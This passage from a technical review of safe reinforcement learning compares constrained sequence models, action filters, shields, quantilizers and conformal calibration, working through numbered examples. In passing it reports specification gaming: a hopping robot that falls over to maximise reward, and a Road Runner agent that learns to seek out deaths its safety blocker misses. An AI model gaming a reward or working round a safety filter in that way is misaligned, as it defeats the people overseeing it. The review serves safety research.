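| Lagrangian method (BCQ-Lag) | 79.5 | 2.67 |
| Imitation of safe recordings only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

Only CDT and the imitator of safe recordings stayed within the limit in every task. The cost token alone clearly wasn't enough. Sampling actions from a learned distribution also helped, although most of the difference in the third row comes from a single task.

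Staying within the limit is a weak form of safety here, since 0.72 times the limit is still about seven violations per episode. That may be acceptable for crossing a painted boundary, but not for entering lava. The recordings weren't safe either, because they came from a Lagrangian algorithm whose cost limit the researchers raised step by step to cover a wide range of costs. Offline training therefore moved the violations to the stage when the recordings were made. The Safety Transformer tries to avoid this by using only safe trajectories.

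The requested cost also doesn't reliably control the actual cost. When Wachi and colleagues ran CDT on nine robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, the cost exceeded the limit in two tasks, reaching 2.23 times the limit in one, and stayed below 5% of it in two others. Their remedy tunes the two numbers in the request and leaves the network unchanged. It starts with a request known to be safe and measures the actual cost. A statistical model then predicts the cost of other requests, and the program tries a new one only if the upper end of the predicted range is within the limit. This method met the limit in all nine tasks. In the task with the worst overshoot, it cut the cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where the best recording scores 1. Their proof covers only the average cost, and the researchers acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments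 may occur when the statistical model is inaccurate.

### Sequence models with a safety check

Some methods combine a sequence model with a check on its output, which makes them close to filters. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the remaining cost to generate several candidate actions, discards those that fail a safety check, and takes the one with the highest expected return from the rest. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also works from recorded data. It subtracts each cost from the budget as it occurs and uses what remains to rule out unsafe actions at every step.

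*ConBaT* (Meng, Vemprala and colleagues, 2023) adds a learned safe set to a Transformer that imitates good driving. A critic is trained to give safe states positive scores and unsafe states negative ones. The designer only has to mark each recording as safe or unsafe. Every state in a safe recording counts as safe. In a recording that ends in a crash, only the last state counts as unsafe, and the steps shortly before it have no label. Training also penalizes scores that drop too quickly from one step to the next, so the score tends to decline before a crash and can serve as a warning.

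During driving, the policy proposes a steering angle and a second critic predicts the score of the next state. If the predicted score is negative, the program searches for the smallest change to the angle that makes the score positive. In the terms of the first section, ConBaT is an action filter that replaces actions using a safety critic.

Meng and colleagues trained ConBaT on one simulated racetrack and ran 128 test drives per track. The imitator alone crashed in every drive. ConBaT never crashed on the training track or on a second track, but crashed in 61.7% of drives on a third. It also needed unsafe recordings to train its critic. On the training track, it crashed in 5.5% of drives when the critic was trained on only 5% of those recordings, and in every drive when the critic was trained on none. The researchers note that the critic may misjudge unfamiliar states and that the search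 may get stuck before finding a safer angle.

### Exploring a new grid within a budget

The methods above learn one task and then repeat it. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to explore a new environment after training, when its network's parameters no longer change. The network receives the history of earlier episodes and adapts to it, much as a language model adapts to examples in a prompt.

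SCARED trains the network on many tasks with a variant of the Lagrangian method. Using a separate multiplier for each episode proved unstable, so all episodes share one. The penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the cost budget. SCARED then updates the multiplier using the episode with the highest average cost.

One test uses a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent observes only its own position and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. The training grids had most of their obstacles and goals near the centre, while the test grids had them near the edges. With cost budgets between 1 and 10, the agent's return rose and its cost fell from one episode to the next, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. Larger budgets led to higher returns.

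The adaptation is impressive, but the agent finds an obstacle by stepping on it. The budget in effect allows this exploration, which works because a mistake counts 1 against the budget and the episode continues. If the obstacles were lava, stepping on the first one would end the episode.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, let the multiplier λ keep changing after training. A second output of the network predicts each action's immediate cost. The program multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the results to sum to one. After each episode, λ rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it stayed below.

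The agent from the first section goes up with probability 0.50. If "up" has a predicted cost of 1 and the other moves have none, that probability falls to about 0.12 with λ at 2 and about 0.007 with λ at 5, but it never reaches zero. λ is zero at the start of each new task, so the first episode has no extra protection.

On the hidden-obstacle grid, the network with this adjustment had a violation rate about five percentage points lower than a similar network without it, and a slightly lower final return. CDT exceeded its budget less often than either, in 10.8% of episodes, but this low rate means little because CDT had not learned to find the goal, which left its final return at only 0.010.

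Counting violations can also mislead because it ignores their size. On a simulated four-legged robot, the adjusted policy exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for the other network. But it exceeded the budget by about 12 in those episodes, compared with 6 for the other network, so the average excess over all episodes was about the same. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the same group, tests an explicit guard that reweights a fixed policy's actions according to predicted future cost, which covers harm beyond the next step.

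### Training on a logical rule

A cost budget can't easily express a rule such as "reach the goal and never touch a bomb". Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A program converts the rule into a small state machine that reads a trajectory and determines whether it obeys. They use a version of this machine that accepts probabilities, so training can adjust the network to make obedience more likely:

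loss = α × rule loss + (1 − α) × prediction loss

The rule loss is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability that a generated trajectory satisfies the rule. When α is zero, the network only imitates its data.

A 2026 experiment tested this on a grid with walls, bombs and goals. An ordinary Decision Transformer always ended on a bomb. Trained on the rule "never touch a bomb" with α at 0.4, it always avoided the bombs but reached the goal in only half of the runs, and its return fell from −1.345 to −1.435. An agent can obey that rule by wandering until time runs out. With the goal included in the rule and α at 0.9, the transformer reached the goal safely every time, with a return of 0.870.

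The method helped the Trajectory Transformer, a related model that predicts states and rewards as well as actions, much less. The "no bombs" rule reduced bomb hits from 64.7% to 47.0%. The combined rule left bomb hits at 65.0%, and only 4.7% of runs obeyed it. The experiments are preliminary, with two or three training runs per setting for the Decision Transformer.

Ansarifard and colleagues got their best results with a Decision Transformer, which doesn't predict states, so they had to train a separate model of the grid to work out where its actions would lead. Their argument that the method needs only the rule, while a shield typically also needs a model of the environment, is therefore only partly true of those results. Unlike a shield, the method can handle rules about reaching a goal, which no check for unsafe actions can enforce.

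### Retraining a model on its own successes

An agent that imitates recordings can't do much better than the best of them. To improve it further, developers can let it act, add its own trajectories to the data and retrain it. The essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* argues that this may be safer than ordinary reinforcement learning. If people never knock over vases in the recordings, a model that imitates their high-scoring runs is unlikely to do so either, even if the reward doesn't account for vases. New harmful behaviors should also spread slowly, because the model assigns them low probability at first, which would give people time to intervene.

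The essay acknowledges that after enough rounds a model could come to treat breaking vases as both normal and rewarding. As safeguards, it suggests keeping human recordings at a fixed share of the data, such as half, and aiming for a high percentile of past rewards instead of the highest possible reward. The essay proposes testing all this in the 2017 gridworlds, but reports no experiments.

The claim that bad behaviour spreads slowly depends on how rare it is at the start. Suppose 1% of human runs break a vase, these runs outscore all others, and the model perfectly imitates the top 5%. Then 20% of the model's runs break a vase in the first round. If the next dataset is half human runs and half model runs, 10.5% of its runs break a vase. That is enough to fill the top 5%, so in the second round every model run breaks one. The claim is much stronger for behaviour that never appears in the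 human runs.

### What separates these policies from a filter

These methods differ from a filter in which part of the system pursues the reward, whether the agent learns by acting, and whether it can still take an action it has reason to consider unsafe.

| Method | What pursues reward | Learns by acting? | Can it take an action judged unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard action filter | A separate agent | Usually | Only through the fallback |
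| Lagrangian method | The policy, which also weighs cost | Usually | Yes |
| CDT | The policy, through the requested return | No | Yes |
| SaFormer | The policy, then a choice among checked actions | No | Not if the check rejects it |
| ConBaT | Nothing; it imitates good driving | No | Only if the correction fails |
| SCARED | The policy, which also weighs cost | Yes, in training | Yes |

A hard filter blocks any action that fails its safety threshold, however high the reward, while a budget allows a risky action with high reward as long as the average cost stays low enough. Policies that sample their actions also tend to give every action some probability. If an agent has a 0.001 chance of choosing a fatal action at each step, it has about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps. A filter can reduce that chance to zero, but only for the fatal actions that its safety estimate correctly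 identifies.

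## What a threshold on a learned probability guarantees

Whether a threshold of 0.95 limits the chance of harm to 5% depends on what the number assigned to each action measures. Papers use "safety probability" for several different quantities.

A shield computes the probability that the agent avoids harm for the next h steps if it takes a given action and then acts as safely as possible. A safety critic predicts the probability of harm under one particular policy, often discounting distant harm. The Safety Transformer scores the available actions by dividing a total of one among them.

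Unlike shares, shields and critics can rate every action in a cell as safe, or every action as dangerous. The table shows a cell with five actions, assuming that a well-trained network divides the total evenly among the safe ones, as Fiorino intends.

| Situation | Shield's estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five actions safe | 1 for each | 0.20 for each |
| Four safe, one fatal | 1 if safe, 0 if fatal | 0.25 if safe, 0 if fatal |
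| One safe, four fatal | 1 if safe, 0 if fatal | 1 if safe, 0 if fatal |
| All five fatal | 0 for each | unclear, but they add up to 1 |

A safe action's share can rise from 0.20 to 1 because the alternatives have become fatal, even though the action itself is no safer. A threshold of 0.15 on a share therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of risk, whereas the same threshold on a shield's estimate would allow an 85% risk of harm.

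The cause is the softmax step that turns raw scores into shares. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the shares unchanged, so five raw scores of −10 give shares of 0.20 each, and so do five raw scores of 10. Even if the raw scores reflected how dangerous the whole cell is, the softmax would remove that information before the filter applied its threshold.

### Why some action always passes

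When n probabilities sum to 1, the largest is always at least 1/n. Fiorino's thresholds, 0.15 for five moves and 0.05 for 15 insulin doses, are both below that, so at least one action always passes the filter. Fiorino's report of never seeing an empty set is therefore no evidence that the filter worked well. Even in a dead end, the filter would let an action through and give no warning.

Raising the threshold can also cause the filter to reject safe actions. In the starting cell of Fiorino's grid, all five actions are safe and each has a share of 0.20. A threshold of 0.25 would make it possible to reject every action, but it would do so even in this cell. With n actions, the threshold must be below 1/n to keep them all when they are equally safe, but a threshold that low can never reject all of them.

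Fiorino set the threshold somewhat below the ideal share of 1/n because real data are uneven. This is a sensible way to avoid rejecting safe actions, but it doesn't limit the risk of the actions that pass. The dissertation lists a mathematical theory of threshold calibration as future work.

### Shares that measure popularity

The meaning of the shares also depends on how the network was trained. For the insulin task, Fiorino used cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the target a low probability. If the target is the dose the demonstrator gave next, the network learns how often demonstrators chose each dose.

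To see why, suppose that demonstrators faced the same situation N times and took action a on n(a) of those occasions. If the network gives that action a share of p(a), the total loss is

loss = −(sum of n(a) × log p(a) over all actions)

The shares add up to one, so raising one means lowering another. The loss is lowest when no such exchange would reduce it, which requires n(a) / p(a) to be the same for every action taken. Therefore, p(a) = n(a) / N.

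In a hypothetical example, demonstrators pass through a cell 100 times. They pause 45 times, go east 30 times, south 20 times and west 5 times, and never go north, which is fatal. The other four actions are equally safe. A perfectly trained network assigns west a probability of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.15 removes west as well as north. With 15 doses to choose from, the average probability is 0.067, so a safe dose falls below Fiorino's threshold of 0.05 if demonstrators chose it less than three-quarters as often as the average dose.

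The grid network may have learned something other than raw action frequencies. Fiorino trained it to match "target safety distributions", and the dissertation's example scores are nearly equal, such as 0.247 and 0.248. If these are real outputs, they probably aren't frequencies. With about 36 visits to each combination of cell and step in the trap's nine-step cycle, chance would usually make the frequencies of equally popular actions differ by several percentage points. Targets that divide the probability evenly among safe actions would explain the scores and keep the threshold from excluding safe actions that were rarely taken. But a designer would already need to know which actions are safe at each step to construct such targets.

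### What a careful demonstrator's habits prove

An action's popularity can still be evidence that it is safe, because a demonstrator who rarely comes to harm can't often take very dangerous actions. This is the best argument for a threshold on shares, and it leads to a simple bound.

In a given situation, let D(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a. Let r(a) be the probability of harm after that action if the demonstrator then continues as usual. The demonstrator's expected risk in this situation is

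ε = sum of D(a) × r(a) over all actions

None of these terms is negative, so none of them can exceed ε. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability at least τ, then

r(a) ≤ ε / D(a) ≤ ε / τ

With ε at 0.003 and τ at 0.15, any action that passes the filter has a risk of at most 0.02. Lowering τ to 0.05 keeps more of the rare safe actions but raises the bound to 0.06. If ε is as large as τ, the bound is useless because it is at least 1.

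The filter uses the network's estimates instead of the true values of D(a). If every estimate is within η of the true value, an action that passes has a true probability of at least τ − η, and its risk is at most ε / (τ − η). If η is 0.05, the first limit above rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

The result is much stronger if the demonstrator never takes a harmful action. D(a) is then zero for every harmful action, so the network's estimate for it is at most η, and no harmful action passes if η is below τ. In Fiorino's example, the fatal move north had a score of 0.009, and the error would have to be more than 16 times larger before the filter let it through. This margin helps explain why a network with only 325 training trajectories could avoid every trap.

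The bound requires the demonstrator's risk ε to be low in the agent's current situation, not just on average. A demonstrator with an average risk of 0.3% might face a 30% risk in one situation out of a hundred and none in the rest. Similarly, η is the largest error in the agent's current situation, but training only reduces the average error on recorded data.

Safe records also don't prove that the demonstrator was safe, except where outcomes are certain. Suppose 1,000 demonstrators reach the lava fork from the first section and half take each route. The short route kills 18.5% of the agents that take it, so about 407 of the 500 survive. If the designer deletes the failures, the short route accounts for 407 of the remaining 907 records, or 45%, and a filter with a threshold of 0.15 would permit it. The deletion also makes ε at the fork look like zero, when its true value was 0.093.

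If nobody deleted any failures, the number of safe records limits ε. For Fiorino's 900 safe insulin trajectories, the 3/n rule used earlier would put the demonstrator's risk over 18 hours below about 0.33%, with 95% confidence. If all starting readings count as one situation and the shares are exact, a first dose that passes the threshold of 0.05 then has a risk of at most 6.7%, which is a meaningful limit but a weak one for a medical treatment.

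### Relative thresholds and separate scores

A designer can also compare each action with the most popular one. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, do this in a version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a method for learning from a fixed set of recordings. The recordings give no reliable evidence about the value of actions they don't contain, so BCQ considers only actions that the recorded policy was reasonably likely to take. A network G learns to predict the recorded actions, and an action stays available if

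G(a | s) / (largest G in state s) > τ

When the relative threshold τ is 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and when τ is 1, it imitates the recordings. In the example with 100 visits, the largest share is 0.45, so a τ of 0.3 is equivalent to an absolute threshold of 0.135 and removes west. A τ of 0.1 keeps west but still removes north.

The advantage is that the cutoff adapts to the number of good options. If 15 doses are equally popular, each has a ratio of 1 and passes, whereas an absolute threshold of 0.3 would reject all of them. The risk bound adapts too. With a relative threshold of 0.3 and ε at 0.003, the limit in the example is 0.003 / 0.135, or about 0.022. But the most popular action always passes, so this filter can't reject everything either.

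BCQ scored higher than the other offline algorithms that Fujimoto and colleagues tested on recordings of a partly trained agent playing Atari games, but they didn't measure harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the recorded policy never takes the best action in some state, BCQ can't find that action, however much data is recorded.

If each action has its own score between 0 and 1, all the scores can be low, so the filter can reject every action. But training these scores usually requires examples of unsafe actions. If every training example is labelled "safe", the network can minimise its loss by giving every action a score of 1. With shares, which sum to 1, raising the probability of the demonstrated action leaves less for the others. A designer with only safe examples therefore has a good reason to use shares, despite their drawbacks.

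### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how often an agent can take an action rather than removing the action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this method, which Jessica Taylor proposed for AI systems whose stated goals leave out something important. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the top 10% (q = 0.1) of a human demonstrator's choices.

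No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the demonstrator. The expected cost of a choice therefore can't exceed 1/q times the demonstrator's expected cost, even if the costs are unknown. If q is 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times the demonstrator's.

A filter on exact shares satisfies the same bound, with τ in place of q. The demonstrator takes any action that passes the filter with a probability of at least τ, so an agent that always takes that action takes it at most 1/τ times as often as the demonstrator. The agent's expected cost is at most about 6.7 times the demonstrator's with a threshold of 0.15, and at most 20 times with a threshold of 0.05.

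The two methods treat rare actions differently. Suppose west has the highest reward in the earlier example, followed by south. A filter with τ at 0.15 removes west, so the agent goes south. A quantilizer with q at 0.15 goes west with probability 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, and south otherwise. The quantilizer earns more reward than the filter under the same limit on harm, and MIRI reports a proof that no other strategy with this limit does better. But if the demonstrator makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 decisions and that action ranks highest, the quantilizer takes it about once in 150 decisions, while the filter removes it.

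Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee depends on what the stated reward leaves out. It holds if the omitted part consists of penalties, possibly with bonuses of limited size, and avoiding harm fits this case. If both penalties and bonuses can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

Carey's experiments were less encouraging. They used human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a reward that missed part of the real goal. One task rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, so an agent that maximised the reward fell over. Quantilizers met the real goal better than reward maximisers in all three tasks, but only the strictest quantilizer, with q at 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation, and only on the hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two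 tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. The networks were trained on samples and only approximated the distributions that the theory assumes.

### From the risk of a step to the risk of an episode

MIRI's announcement also warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Filters on shares have the same weakness, because the factor of 1/τ can apply at every step. For example, suppose a corridor has three junctions, and only an agent that turns left at all three dies. The demonstrator turns left with probability 0.16 at each junction, so it dies in about 0.4% of runs (0.16^3). A threshold of 0.15 permits every left turn, so an agent that prefers turning left dies in every run, about 244 times as often as the demonstrator.

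The bound ε / τ is correct at each junction, but it gets weaker closer to the danger. The demonstrator's risk is 0.4% at the first junction, 2.6% after one left turn and 16% after two, so the limits on the risk of turning left are about 2.7%, 17% and 107%. The last limit has no effect, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Exact risk estimates don't remove this problem. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound for shields that permit an action only if its risk is at most λ. If the starting state is safe and at least one action always passes, then

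risk over n steps ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n

With λ at 0.05 and four steps, the limit is 18.5%, which equals the risk of the lava route. With λ at 0.01 and 100 steps, it is 63%. Keeping the limit at 5% over 100 steps requires a λ of about 0.0005. A longer horizon may make a shield safer in a particular environment, as it did at the lava fork, but it doesn't lower the general limit.

With an absolute threshold on risk, an agent may reach a state where every action fails. Shields that compare each action with the safest one avoid this, but Scarbro and colleagues point out that the safest action may itself be very dangerous, so these shields can't limit the risk of an episode. They suggest treating a state with no passing action as an early warning. If a threshold on shares is low enough to allow every action in a safe cell, some action always passes, so the threshold never gives this warning.

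A shield could instead record the risks already taken. This helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that it can't solve the problem completely. For example, an agent might start in one of two rooms with equal probability, where each room has a safe door and a fatal door. If the designer accepts an overall risk of 0.5, a policy that uses the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets this limit, whichever room it is, but an agent that uses it in both rooms always dies.

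When the agent chooses the fatal door in the left room, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the door interferes with an acceptable policy, but permitting the fatal door in both rooms allows a policy under which the agent always dies. Heck and colleagues prove that for any cap strictly between zero and one, there is an environment where no shield can both guarantee the cap and never interfere with an acceptable policy. With a cap of zero, a classical shield does both.

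They propose several compromises. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible on the paths it didn't take, so it never blocks an acceptable policy but can let the agent exceed the cap. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about those paths, which guarantees the cap but made the shield too cautious to be much use in their tests. A "saturated" shield allows selected risks, such as the fatal door in the left room only, until it can't allow any further policy without breaking the cap.

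Heck and colleagues used logs of agents' choices to build shields that approach saturation. The table compares these with a shield that only limits how much each action adds to the lowest achievable risk. The agents in these tests ignored safety. Each entry gives the risk of a whole run, and the percentages are the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Environment | Cap | No shield | Step-by-step shield | Shield from logs |
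|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.000 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Drone delivery | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Larger drone task | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

The step-by-step shield blocked almost everything in the corridor and almost nothing in the next two environments. In the last environment it stayed within the cap and was more permissive than the shield built from logs, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. All of these shields had an exact model of the environment, and learned probabilities would add their own errors. Heck and colleagues also show that a shield can lose its guarantee if it changes between steps rather than between episodes, even when every version is safe.

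### Calibrating a threshold on unsafe examples

A designer can also set the threshold by testing the filter on known cases. Much recent work does this with conformal calibration, a statistical method that gives a guarantee however inaccurate the score is. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to a robot that navigates from camera images. A trained network gives each proposed action a danger score, and conformal calibration sets the threshold on that score.

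1. The designer stops training the network, so the scoring rule is fixed.
2. The designer collects n unsafe actions that the network has never seen and ranks their danger scores from lowest to highest.
3. For an acceptable miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ × (n + 1), rounded down.
4. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold, and a backup policy takes over.

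With 99 unsafe calibration actions and δ at 0.05, k is 5. A new unsafe action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score, which has a probability of at most 5%. The method needs at least 19 unsafe examples for a miss rate of 5%, and 99 for 1%. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same method for a robot that must avoid spills, and takes the sequence of actions that caused the spill from each failed run.

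The 5% miss rate is the probability that the filter accepts an unsafe action, not the probability that an accepted action is unsafe. Suppose an agent proposes 500 unsafe and 500 safe actions, and the filter accepts 25 of the unsafe ones and 100 of the safe ones. Its miss rate is 5%, but one in five accepted actions is unsafe. If the learned score separates safe from unsafe actions poorly, the filter has to refuse more safe actions to keep the same miss rate, so a larger share of the accepted actions is unsafe. The guarantee covers only one step, and it is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a higher miss rate.

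The larger difficulty for safe exploration is that new unsafe actions must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Mootz and colleagues keep the robot's planner fixed, which makes this plausible, but a learning agent changes its behaviour with every update. The Road Runner agent described earlier learned to seek out the deaths that its blocker missed, and calibration on its earlier behaviour would not have prevented this.

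*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold while the system runs. The program records how far each safety prediction was too optimistic and requires a larger margin after large errors. If errors become too frequent, the margin becomes infinite and a safe backup policy takes control. According to Mootz and colleagues, such adaptive methods bound a long-run average. This suits a changing agent better but offers little protection where the first error is fatal. The method also starts with no record of errors, so the first action should ideally be one already known to be safe.

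Other researchers calibrate different parts of the system. Scarbro and colleagues calibrate the perception of a simulated airplane that must stay on a taxiway. The perception network outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates on whole runs, which avoids adding up the risks of single steps. If k of N test runs are unsafe, the probability that the next run is unsafe is at most (k + 1) / (N + 1). With no failures in 999 runs, the bound is 0.1%. But the result applies to one fixed policy, so a learning agent would need a new set of test runs after every update.

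A designer could also calibrate the Safety Transformer's threshold, since the conformal method works with any score. A program could generate as many fatal moves as calibration required for Fiorino's grid, but a miss rate of 5% for a real patient would require at least 19 examples of unsafe doses. Training on safe records was meant to avoid the need for such examples.

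## Situations missing from the training data

A calibrated threshold is reliable only in situations like those in the calibration data. An exploring agent will also reach cells, histories and sometimes whole environments that the recorded data doesn't include, and the filter has to score actions there too.

### Cells that nobody entered

As in the warehouse example, safe records alone don't show whether a cell is missing because it is forbidden or because nobody happened to visit it. Fiorino gives an example from the five-by-five grid, where the moving trap occupies the centre cell, (2, 2), for three steps in every nine. The cell is safe at the other six, but if the demonstrators never entered it, the Safety Transformer would classify it as unsafe at every step. The agent would then stay out of it and might miss the best route. Pessimistic shields can also block safe cells, but they may allow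 them again after new data. The Safety Transformer doesn't change during reinforcement learning, so nothing the agent does can correct the mistake.

This error is at least on the side of caution. It arises when demonstrators often stood next to a cell but never entered it, so the training data contains many examples of the situation and none of the action. The result is harder to predict when the situation itself is missing, because training adjusts the network's output for the recorded histories and others like them. For a very different history, nothing prevents the network from giving a fatal action a better score than a safe one.

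Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the situations an agent later meets. Fiorino argues that the Safety Transformer framework avoids the distribution shift that affects offline learning, because the agent learns from its own experience. This is true of the agent's policy, but the filter is still exposed to distribution shift because it learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The agent also seeks reward, so it may go to places that careful demonstrators had no reason to visit.

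Mistakes can make the mismatch worse. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) recounts an older result by Ross and Bagnell about programs that imitate a demonstrator. If such a program errs on a fraction ε of decisions in the situations the demonstrator would face, the bound on its expected errors over an episode of T steps is T²ε. The bound grows with T² because a single error can take the program somewhere unfamiliar, where it may err at every remaining step. With ε at 0.001 and 24 steps, the bound is 0.576 errors per episode, compared with 0.024 (Tε) if errors did not lead to further errors.

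### Extending safety to neighbouring cells

An agent can estimate the safety of a cell it has never entered if similar cells are similarly safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces SafeMDP, an algorithm based on this assumption. Every state has an unknown safety value, and the agent can get a noisy measurement of it only by visiting that state. The agent must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold τ. Moves are deterministic, and the agent knows where each one leads.

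A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses measurements at some points to predict the values at others. For each state it gives a mean prediction μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small near measured states and large far from them. SafeMDP then works as follows:

1. The agent starts in a set of states that the designer knows to be safe.
2. For each state, the program computes the interval μ(s) ± √β × σ(s), where β controls how cautious it is. The lower end is l(s).
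3. The program classifies a state s as safe if the safe set contains some state s′ for which l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ τ. Here d is the distance between the two states, and L is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.
4. It adds s to the set the agent may visit only if the agent can get there in one step from that set and can get back to it through safe states.
5. Among the states in this set, it looks for those where a good measurement would allow it to classify more states as safe. It picks the most uncertain one.
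6. The agent takes the shortest safe path there and measures the safety value. The program updates its predictions and returns to step 2.

The process stops when no measurement could enlarge the safe set or when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

For example, suppose a robot is exploring a frozen pond and needs ice at least 5 cm thick. The thickness of neighbouring cells differs by at most 2 cm. A single measurement may be off by 0.5 cm, and repeated measurements reduce the error to 0.1 cm. Five cells lie in a row, with true thicknesses of 9, 8, 7.2, 6 and 5.5 cm. The robot starts in cell 1, knowing only that this cell is safe. The table leaves out the Gaussian process and uses only the limit on how much the thickness can differ between neighbouring cells.

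| Measurement | Reading | Minimum thickness here | Minimum thickness of the next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Cell 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Cell 3, once | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Cell 3, repeated | 7.2 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Cell 4, repeated | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

The first two readings allow the robot to enter cells 2 and 3. After one reading in cell 3, the ice in cell 4 might still be only 4.7 cm thick, so the robot needs more readings before it can enter cell 4. It never enters cell 5, although the ice there would hold, because even a perfect reading of 6 cm in cell 4 would guarantee only 4 cm in cell 5.

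Suppose the robot could slide into a hollow beside cell 2 but not climb out. The reading in cell 2 guarantees 5.5 cm of ice in the hollow, so the hollow passes the test in step 3. It fails the test in step 4 because the robot couldn't return.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters a state below the threshold during the run. They also prove that it eventually explores every state that this kind of reasoning can show to be safe, up to the chosen accuracy. An unvisited cell therefore stays closed only if no measurement the agent can safely make would rule out danger.

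### The need for a warning signal

SafeMDP needs a quantity that gets worse gradually as the agent approaches danger. In the island navigation test from the first section, that quantity is the agent's distance to the nearest water, which changes by at most one cell per move. An agent three cells from the water can be sure that every neighbouring cell is at least two cells from it. With lava that gives no such signal, safe cells might have a value of 1 and lava a value of 0. The value can then drop by 1 in a single step, so a value of 1 doesn't guarantee that the next cell is safe.

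Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) object in *A Learnable Safety Measure* that designers usually have to choose this signal themselves, and that it only indicates what might cause a failure. They propose learning it instead. Their measure counts the actions in a state that leave the agent able to avoid failure forever. In their toy example, a spaceship hovers above a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. At one height, only a single thruster setting prevents an eventual crash, so the measure is 1. One level lower, the ship hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing, so the measure is 0.

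This measure requires no expert knowledge of what signals danger, but the program has to learn it partly from failures. Heim and colleagues can guarantee safety only once the estimate has converged. They recommend the method for systems where failures are costly but not critical.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a real map of Mars. The simulated rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre cells. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold limited it to 25. One corner had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without taking any unsafe actions.

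The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the requirement that it be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Without the preference for informative measurements in step 5, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

These results support the algorithm's design more than the proof. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, aiming for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula would have made the intervals on the order of a hundred times as wide, and the rover would hardly have moved. Getting both safety and useful exploration also required tuning the Gaussian process to this terrain.

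### When the safety limit changes

SafeMDP never removes a state from its safe set, so it can't handle a limit that becomes stricter. If the robot on the pond picks up a load and needs 7 cm of ice, cell 4 is no longer safe, although the ice hasn't changed.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm for changing limits called MASE. Each action has an unknown safety cost between 0 and 1, and the agent knows the current limit on that cost but not future limits. For every action, the program keeps an estimated cost μ and a margin of error Γ. It permits the action only if

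μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a) ≤ current limit

An action with an estimated cost of 0.2 and a margin of 0.1 passes the filter if the limit is 0.35 but not if it is 0.25. An action unlike anything the agent has tried has a wide margin, so the filter usually rejects it.

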